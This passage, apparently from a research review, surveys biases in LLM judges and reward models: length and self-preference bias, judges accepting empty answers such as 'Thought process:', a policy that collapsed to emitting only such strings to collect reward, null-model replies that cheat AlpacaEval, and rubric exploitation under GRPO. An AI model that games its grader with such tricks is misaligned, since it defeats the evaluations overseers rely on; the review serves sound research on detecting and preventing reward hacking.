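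*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preference for longer answers with people's. A language model rewrote answers to be wordier, then rewrote them back, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. Trained reward models and language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the wordier version about 60% of the time. Of the five features tested, the judges differed most from human votes on length and vagueness. The judges also preferred answers that flattered or agreed with the user 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A paragraph telling the user her feelings are valid makes an answer both longer and more agreeable, so it could benefit from both biases.

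All of these results except the reward models' come from pairwise comparisons, the format used in preference tuning. They are weaker evidence about bias in the scores from 1 to 10 that a judge gives in reinforcement learning.

### From longer chosen answers to a longer-winded policy

Long chosen answers don't by themselves show that a judge is biased. In the pairs that Ettinger and colleagues built for Olmo 3 Think, the larger of two models always wrote the chosen answer, so any difference in length comes from the models, not from a judge. Isolating the judge's effect requires keeping the answers fixed and changing only the labels.

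In an ablation in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of labelling pairs of answers from two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. One version of the dataset always marked the larger model's answer as chosen, and the other used GPT-4o's choice. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs. They then ran DPO with each set of labels, starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT both times.

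The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters (two or three sentences) longer on AlpacaEval's prompts. The two models' averages over eleven benchmarks were close (62.9 with GPT-4o's labels, 63.4 with the size rule), but the GPT-4o version did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. Geng and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-4o favours longer answers and DPO passed that preference on to the policy.

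That explanation is plausible, since only the labels differed. But GPT-4o may have picked longer answers in the disputed pairs because they were more complete, and the experiment doesn't show whether the extra sentences were padding. The rule GPT-4o was compared with may also favour longer answers, because larger models often write more. The experiment covers only preference tuning, so it doesn't show what would happen if GPT-4o then scored the same policy in reinforcement learning.

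Another experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how far DPO can extend a small difference. Before this training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, it barely changed.

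Every pair in that experiment differed in the same direction, whereas a judge's length bias decides only some pairs, so its effect should be much weaker. Still, DPO learns the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and it can make the policy write answers much longer than any in its data. Capping the length of the chosen answers would not prevent this if the rejected ones were consistently shorter.

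Length may also explain some of the improvement that developers see after DPO. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO at three sizes. DPO improved their win rates even against baseline answers of similar length, but the gain was larger on ordinary AlpacaEval, where longer answers could help.

On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, length correction lowered the win rate of one DPO-trained Mistral model, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, from 34.9% to 30.0%. It raised the win rate of an older version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, from 15.8% to 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues note that the largest falls in rank were among open models trained on preference feedback. Those models may have learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers, but this is a guess, because Dubois and colleagues didn't trace their training data.

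*RM-Bench* (2024) reports that when trained reward models more often preferred a good concise answer to a bad wordy one, their policies tended to depend less on length for their AlpacaEval scores. This is a correlation, and a reward model differs from a prompted judge, but it suggests that a grader's length bias affects the policy.

In reinforcement learning, GRPO compares answers within a group, so a bonus for length still favors the longer ones whenever their lengths differ, which they almost always do. A policy that DPO has already made wordy can then learn to write even longer answers.

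### Does a judge prefer its own answers, or better ones?

The obvious test for self-preference is whether a judge rates its own answers higher than other judges do. Dubois and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, in which Mistral Large won 45.5% of comparisons with the GPT-4 Turbo baseline when it judged itself and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

The three other models in the comparison also scored 4 to 10 points higher with Mistral Large as the judge, so its bias towards its own answers may be smaller than it looks. Mistral Large may have rated the baseline's answers lower than GPT-4 Turbo did, or GPT-4 Turbo may have favored its own. Mistral Large also ranked itself below both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, so any self-preference wasn't strong enough to change the order.

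In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They fine-tuned models on a small number of examples to tell their own summaries from others, and the skill generalised well. By varying the fine-tuning task, they obtained evaluators with different levels of self-recognition, and self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. They checked several confounders, none of which explained the correlation away, and called their results initial evidence.

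The main objection to claims of self-preference bias is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Work from 2025 tries to separate bias from answer quality by using reference judges, which these papers call gold judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures how much higher a judge scores its own answers than the reference judges do. If the reference judges give an answer an 8 and the judge that wrote it also gives it an 8, that judge shows no bias. By this measure, answer style and the judge's post-training data both affected self-preference.

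This design depends on the accuracy of its reference judges. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses a panel of them to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer really is better, from bias, where it isn't. Human annotators agreed with the panel on 84.7% of the cases it labeled legitimate but on only 43.8% of those it labeled biased. Some of the bias found this way is probably a difference of opinion about hard cases.

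In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided generated prose because its style and quality are so hard to separate. Their judges instead rated selections that models had made in a task with no correct answer. When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and after controls for quality and for how harsh each judge was, a small effect remained in the opposite direction. But labelling selections of matched quality as the judge's own raised their scores, and labelling them as another model's lowered their scores, regardless of which model had actually made them.

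Developers can easily leave the labels out of a training pipeline, but they can't easily remove the writing style. A selection task has little writing style, so Chae and colleagues' blind result is compatible with Panickssery and colleagues' explanation that a model may stop preferring its own text when it lacks the clues to recognise it.

A judge's bias towards its own writing could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the judge favours text it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, credit this idea to Wataoka and colleagues (2024). The difference matters for training because rewording the answers might remove the bias if it comes from the judge recognising its own writing. If the judge favours predictable text, the bias would extend to any model with a similar style.

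There is no good single figure for self-preference in 2026 judges. In Soumik's comparison of answers by Gemini and Claude, judges' preferences varied, and judges did not consistently favor their own model family. Dubois and colleagues' figures come from models that are now more than two years old.

### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues (2025), whose work Nik Khah and Bahreini cite, showed that judges' self-preference extends to models related to them by training data or lineage, a bias known as preference leakage. It is possible in Olmo 3 Instruct because GPT-4.1 served as both author and grader.

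In preference tuning, the effect depends on how often the judge grades its own or related models' answers. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 60% of evenly matched pairs. If one of its answers appears in every pair, someone who knew only which model wrote each answer could guess the chosen one 60% of the time. If its answers appear in a tenth of the pairs, that falls to 51% across all pairs. Collecting answers from twenty or more models, as Olmo 3 Instruct does, therefore reduces the effect of strict self-preference. It helps less against preference leakage, because several of those models may have learned from the judge or its relatives.

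Self-preference works differently in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes all the answers in a group and any bonus they share cancels out. The bias can affect the advantages only if some answers resemble the judge's own writing more than others. Suppose earlier training has taught the policy to write like the judge in half of its answers. The judge will then score those answers higher than the rest, and the style will spread until there is little variation left to reward. In Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and later served as the chat judge, which creates the conditions for this, but whether it happened is unknown.

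There is much less evidence for this path than for length. The studies of self-preference described above measure how judges behave, not what happens to a policy trained on their labels. A direct test, similar to Geng and colleagues' ablation, would label the same pairs of answers twice, once with a judge related to one of the models that wrote them and once with an equally capable judge that isn't.

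### How a model's own judging changes with training

Some developers use the policy as its own judge. If training makes a model's writing more predictable and also makes the model prefer predictable writing, each round of self-grading could reinforce the last. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training has these two effects in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They followed each from the base model through SFT and DPO, and OLMo-2 also through a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

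Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To measure predictability, the researchers fed the stories to the other family's base model and recorded the average surprisal, the negative log of the probability it gave each actual next token. For Zephyr, the average fell from 2.11 for stories by its own base model to 1.58 for stories by its SFT version, roughly the difference between choosing among eight equally likely tokens and choosing among five. DPO's stories were about as predictable as SFT's. Average surprisal for the OLMo-2 stories also fell by 7% to 9% after training.

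Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and estimated how much predictability affected the verdict, holding length fixed. When they asked which story was better, no trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The estimate is rough because there were only ten prompts, but growth of more than about 5 points is unlikely even for the pairs that differed most.

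Sensitivity to length changed more. When the models judged which of two stories was more creative, doubling a story's length hardly affected the OLMo-2 base model's verdict but raised the final model's chance of picking that story by about 7 percentage points. For Zephyr, the effect grew from about 8 points to 14. The judges also became more sensitive to the order in which the stories were shown. On average, swapping the two stories changed the OLMo-2 judge's probabilities by 0.15 before training and 0.37 after, and Zephyr's by 0.15 before and 0.21 after.

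The results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the question was which story was "better", training still increased Zephyr's preference for length but moved OLMo-2 further against long stories. Training also made the models' answers about which text was "more creative" unreliable. Both base models usually picked a story over the same words in random order, but none of the trained models did so reliably, and Zephyr's SFT version picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. The length results for "better", on which the two model families disagree, therefore deserve more weight.

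The researchers also cut stories off at 220 tokens, so some of the longest ones stopped mid-sentence, and any low scores for those stories may reflect the missing endings rather than their length. No judge graded stories from its own model family, so the experiment does not test self-preference.

As with length, a preference for predictable writing wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. In a follow-up, the researchers tried to get Zephyr to write less predictable stories of equal quality. Raising the sampling temperature made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a river missing from a map turned out not to have existed for centuries, but a paragraph later someone had erased it. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six.

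Zephyr is the more worrying case for a developer who lets a policy grade itself. Its preference for longer stories grew under both questions, mostly with DPO. If such a model labelled its own answers for another round of DPO, it could lead the next version to write even longer ones. This is one possible reason why answers grew longer in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

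## Empty answers that judges mark as correct

Length bias and self-preference affect how a judge ranks real answers, but some judges also accept answers with no content. Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning on questions with a known answer. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and outputs whether the response matches the reference answer. Developers use a language model because rule-based checkers often fail to match equivalent answers such as 45° and π/4. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that such checkers rejected 14% of correct answers to maths problems.

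### Ten answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten empty answers. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were stock openings: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

They submitted each one as the response to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. GSM8K (grade school), MATH (high school) and AIME (a much harder contest) contain maths problems, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover many subjects. None of the ten responses answers anything, so every acceptance is an error, and the share a judge accepts is its false-positive rate.

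Seven of the ten judges were general-purpose models that all got the same prompt, with instructions to reject any solution that was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". The other three were specialised judges that their developers had trained to compare answers with references. The table gives false-positive rates in percent for eight of the ten.

| Judge | ":" on GSM8K | "Thought process:" on GSM8K | Average, all answers and benchmarks | Highest single rate |
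|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 89.2 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8 | 90.9 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 21.1 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.0 | 2.6 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 0.7 | 37.9 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

Average acceptance rates hide large differences between benchmarks. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on Multi-subject RLVR but 28.2% on AIME, whereas GPT-4o accepted 21.5% on GSM8K and 3.6% on AIME. The rate also depends on the exact string. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" for 40.1% of GSM8K problems and its Japanese equivalent for 0.5%.

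An ordinary accuracy test would miss this weakness. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), yet it marked two-thirds of the empty answers as correct. Real answers almost always end in a result, so a test built from them rarely includes a response without one.

Blocking the ten strings wouldn't help much either. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million words and short sentences for phrases similar to the three English openings. GPT-4o marked one of the phrases they found, "Let's do this step by step.", as correct on half of the GSM8K problems.

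### The policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, and using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge that provided the reward. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

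A small penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the collapse. Many normal answers begin with words like these, so the policy probably only had to learn to stop early.

Huang and colleagues observed a similar collapse with a different judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned for grading. Their policy ended up writing either a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, even though a rule-based checker graded every response first and the judge graded only those the checker rejected.

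Both collapses happened in reinforcement learning, with judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts. The same error should matter less in preference tuning, where the candidates usually come from ordinary models that produce real answers, so the judge usually has no empty answer to choose.

### Why a judge accepts nothing

Judge size has an inconsistent effect on how often judges accept empty answers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance. These false positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

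Zhao and colleagues suggest a different explanation for each range of model sizes. The smallest model may reject anything that doesn't literally match the reference, and the next two may accept a loose resemblance. The mid-sized models compare the response with the reference properly. The largest may solve the problem themselves and compare their own result with the reference, without really grading the response. The researchers had seen Claude 4 do this occasionally, and other models rarely.

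They tested this last idea by removing the question from the prompt, since a judge can't solve a problem it hasn't seen. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But on NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must cause most of the errors on those questions.

Another of their experiments supports the idea more strongly than they claim. They let four judges reason in writing before giving a verdict and took the majority verdict from five attempts. Each cell shows the average false-positive rate in percent, first for direct verdicts and then for verdicts with reasoning.

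| Judge | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

With reasoning, every judge accepted the most empty answers on the easiest problems and the fewest on the hardest, and on each benchmark the larger model of each family accepted more than the smaller one. This would be expected if a judge solves the problem itself and accepts any answer when its own solution matches the reference. The Llama models' direct verdicts were quite different. Llama 3 8B can solve few AIME problems even with written reasoning, but it accepted 82% of the empty answers to them without it, which self-solving can't explain.

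Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, provide indirect evidence that judges rely on their own answers. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to grade against the reference given. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected responses that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's own answer. GPT-5, the newest judge tested, followed the reference much better, and its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. However, none of the responses were empty.

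Having a judge solve the problem first can help. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges were much better at spotting wrong answers after answering the question themselves, when they knew the right answer. In that method, the judge checks the response against its own answer. The problem with empty responses would arise if the judge checked the reference against its own answer instead.

A simpler explanation is that judges accept answers when uncertain. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessed feedback on 366 faulty student programs and recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of the errors made by its three best small judges were wrong acceptances, though that share also depends on how many of the answers were wrong. In *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges*,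 Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) estimated how often judges mark an answer correct when they aren't applying the criteria properly. Their estimates were 69% for GPT-4, 99% for Llama 2 70B, and 19% for JudgeLM-7B, a model trained for judging.

A judge's bias towards answering yes would do the most harm with empty answers, because an answer like "Thought process:" doesn't contradict the reference the way a wrong number does. This could explain the Llama results, but not why GPT-4o accepts "Solution" much more often than the same word in Japanese.

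The layout of the prompt may also contribute. In Zhao and colleagues' prompt, the reference comes straight after the response, so a judge might read an unfinished opening and the correct result that follows it as one answer. But the layout can't be sufficient on its own, because Qwen2.5-72B accepted nothing on GSM8K when the question was removed and the order stayed the same.

Huang and colleagues argue that judges that write out their reasoning are more likely to accept empty answers than judges trained to return only a classification, because a misleading response can influence the reasoning. One such classifier, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted 0.2% of answers made only of symbols, against 29.5% for their own reasoning judge. But most of Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose judges made the same error while answering with a single word, so written reasoning isn't necessary for it. A judge's training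 may matter more than whether it reasons.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that the larger judge accepted fewer empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of the symbol-only answers, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3%. Huang and colleagues' prompt for judges without special training left out the question and told them to reject nonsense, so the poor results of large judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests may depend on the prompt.

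### Training a judge to reject openings

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on many answers that begin like a solution but never solve the problem. They started with the training data for Multi-sub RM, 160,000 real responses, each with a question, a reference answer and a yes-or-no label from Qwen2.5-72B. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical one is "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all of these sentences "no" and checked that none of the ten test answers was among them.

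Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on the combined data produced two judges called Master-RM, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The smaller one accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case, while the larger one accepted 0.8% and 5.4%. Both also learned to reject punctuation and openings in other languages, which is encouraging because the extra examples were English sentences.

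Most of the improvement came from ordinary judge training, though. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty answers before any training as a judge. Multi-sub RM, the same model trained on the original 160,000 examples, accepted 1.1%. The truncated answers removed most of what was left, including an 11.5% rate for blank answers on NaturalReasoning. (The labels for those original examples came from one of the most easily fooled judges in the study, which evidently graded real answers well enough to teach from.)

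Master-RM-7B showed little sign of having become too strict after training on thousands of extra rejections. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, against 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. On VerifyBench, a test of grading against references, its accuracy was 94.5%, against 95.0% for Multi-sub RM. On the harder version, its accuracy was 84.4%, against 82.5%.

Zhao and colleagues report no reinforcement-learning run with Master-RM as the source of reward. This is the most important gap, because a policy can try far more than ten strings and will keep using any that works. The training examples also cover only the beginnings of answers. The researchers note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, might fool a judge too, but they leave this to future work.

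For maths, leaving the question out of the judge's prompt is an easier defence. It works less well for general questions, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

### Grading without a reference answer

All of these false-positive rates come from tasks with reference answers, so they give little evidence of how a judge would grade "Thought process:" as a reply to someone asking for advice about lending money to a sister. If the judge has been accepting empty answers because its own solution matches the reference, the error can't occur in the same way without a reference. A general bias towards yes could still raise a score, but a judge grading from 1 to 10 can also choose among several low scores for a poor answer. Some chat training mixes the two cases. Olmo 3's chat judge, for example, has references for only some prompts,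 and Zhao and colleagues didn't test it.

The best-known result for open-ended tasks comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested "null models", which give the same reply to every instruction, on three benchmarks graded by a version of GPT-4. The best reply won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after length correction, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The first two benchmarks compare pairs of answers and MT-Bench scores them singly, so the weakness affected both formats that developers use in training. Length correction raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 76.9% because the reply was short.

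A policy is unlikely to produce such a reply by chance in training, because the researchers designed it to confuse the judge about what it was comparing and then refined it with an automated search. Simpler constant replies, which praised themselves or asked for a high rating, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 could therefore recognise an ordinary empty answer when it had a real one beside it. This is less reassuring for reinforcement learning with single scores, where the judge may have nothing to compare the answer with.

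Newer judges seem harder to fool, at least when they have a reference. In a November 2026 audit of seven judges, Lyu and colleagues found that some accepted almost no empty strings. Evidence on open-ended grading is thinner, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the null-model test on 2026 judges. The closest result is from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which added fixed, meaningless padding to answers on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers to instructions. Its measure of how much the padding swayed the verdict was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models. Because the padded answers still had real content, the test shows that stronger judges are less easily swayed by filler, but not how they would score an answer made only of filler.

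## What happens when reinforcement learning optimises against a judge

Reward hacking is obvious when a policy answers every question with "Thought Process:", but it is usually harder to see. The policy improves for a while by any standard, and after some point only its grader's scores keep rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern before language-model judges were common in training, and later experiments with judges have copied its design.

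### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which output a single number and take no instructions or rubric. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because having people rate every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preference labels and optimised a policy against each one. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell.

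For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved. $\alpha$ sets how much the policy gains from moving, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks. With $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 and returns to zero when $d$ is 12.2. The size of the small reward model hardly affected $\alpha$, so increasing it helped mainly by lowering $\beta$.

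Ordinary random error can't produce that fall in true quality. Suppose a grader's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues prove that each extra point of score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Since quality did fall in their experiments, either the noise was less ordinary than this or some of the error was a bias that the policy could exploit.

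A penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not help much. At a given distance from that policy, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but left the large model's score unchanged, so it worked like stopping training early. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. They prove, in a simplified model, that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

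$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly. If $p$ = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 24%. The same square-root-of-a-logarithm curve fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of truth. A judge that simply follows a prompt has no $M$, so the formula says little about how far a developer can safely push against one.

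### Undeserved credit under a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar design to study language models that mark answers against rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts in one set of runs and 19,800 science prompts in another. All the rubric weights were positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

The runs within each subject differed only in the judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same rubrics. A criterion counted towards the reference reward only if all three models marked it as met.

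To see what training was teaching, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of a criterion, $N$ is 1 if the judge credits it now but did not at the previous check, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the policy's answer about the sister and the loan has just begun to earn credit for "offers wording the user can say aloud" (weight 5) and "suggests some other form of help" (weight 3). If the panel accepts the wording but finds no other help in the answer, the rate is 3/8, or about 38%.

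| Training judge | Wrongly credited criteria before training, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% medicine, 19.8% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% medicine, 5.5% science | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge in medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the weak-judge policy's score also rose and then fell, going from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 before losing about a fifth of that gain. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned more reference reward, but their exploitation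 rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. The easy improvements come early, and once they run out, a larger share of what the judge newly credits will be credited by mistake. The falling reference reward is therefore a clearer sign of harm.

The remaining 15–28% under the strong judge is also hard to interpret. On answers that medical and science experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (a macro-F1 score of about 80 in both subjects, where 100 is perfect), so some of the criteria the panel rejected may have deserved credit. GPT-4o-mini scored only 4 to 6 points lower on the same test, a small gap given how differently the training runs turned out. Each run also used only one random seed.

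### Two judges with the same weaknesses

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had gone wrong in each. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge credited it when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. For example, a rubric might require a clear refusal and an offer to help the sister draw up a budget. A judge could err by accepting the refusal alone, by treating "I want to support you" as an offer to help with the budget, or by accepting any remark about money.

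The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. One language model wrote the descriptions and another sorted them, which may have made the two judges look more alike than they are. Still, the result suggests that a developer who switches to a better judge between preference tuning and reinforcement learning will get fewer errors, but not necessarily different ones. For example, an answer that mentions every topic but says little about any of them could be scored too highly at both stages.

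### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly could reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the strong-judge medical policy with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

Without a rubric, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Even in the closest of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

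The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Less than 9% was on criteria about errors or unwanted content. Over training, the policy went from satisfying 28% of the first group to 43%, while the share of the second group it satisfied fell slightly. A rubric for the sister question could list ten useful things to say and still deduct nothing for a page of text that makes the one sentence the user needed hard to find. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

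The instructions for the rubric-free comparison probably widened the gap, because they told the panel to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. However, the length bias found in many judges would narrow the gap, and the preference for the starting model also appeared on HealthBench prompts, though it was much weaker there (57% of the pairs with a clear winner).

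A stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one.

### Knowing when to stop without another judge

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Then they compute how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

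$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

This value is normally negative. As it approaches zero, what the policy writes without the criteria gets closer to what it would write if given them.

The measure works because the policy is already good at following a rubric it can read. Before any training, it earned a reference reward of 0.75 on the medical prompts with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it. Reinforcement learning with the weak judge never raised the no-rubric reward above 0.38.

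In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the reference reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. The training judge's own reward didn't reveal the problem, since it was highest at or near the end. But the gap uses the rubric as its target, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. With the strong judges, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the starting model when it judged without a rubric.

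### Judges that reason before scoring

The difference between Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges may be partly due to reasoning, since GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model and GPT-4o-mini is not. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges within one model family in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B score answers from 0 to 9, then used the scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning to score accurately. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO, and GPT-OSS-120B, as the reference judge, scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. It was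 less independent than Mahmoud and colleagues' panel because the judges that supplied the reward had learned from its outputs.

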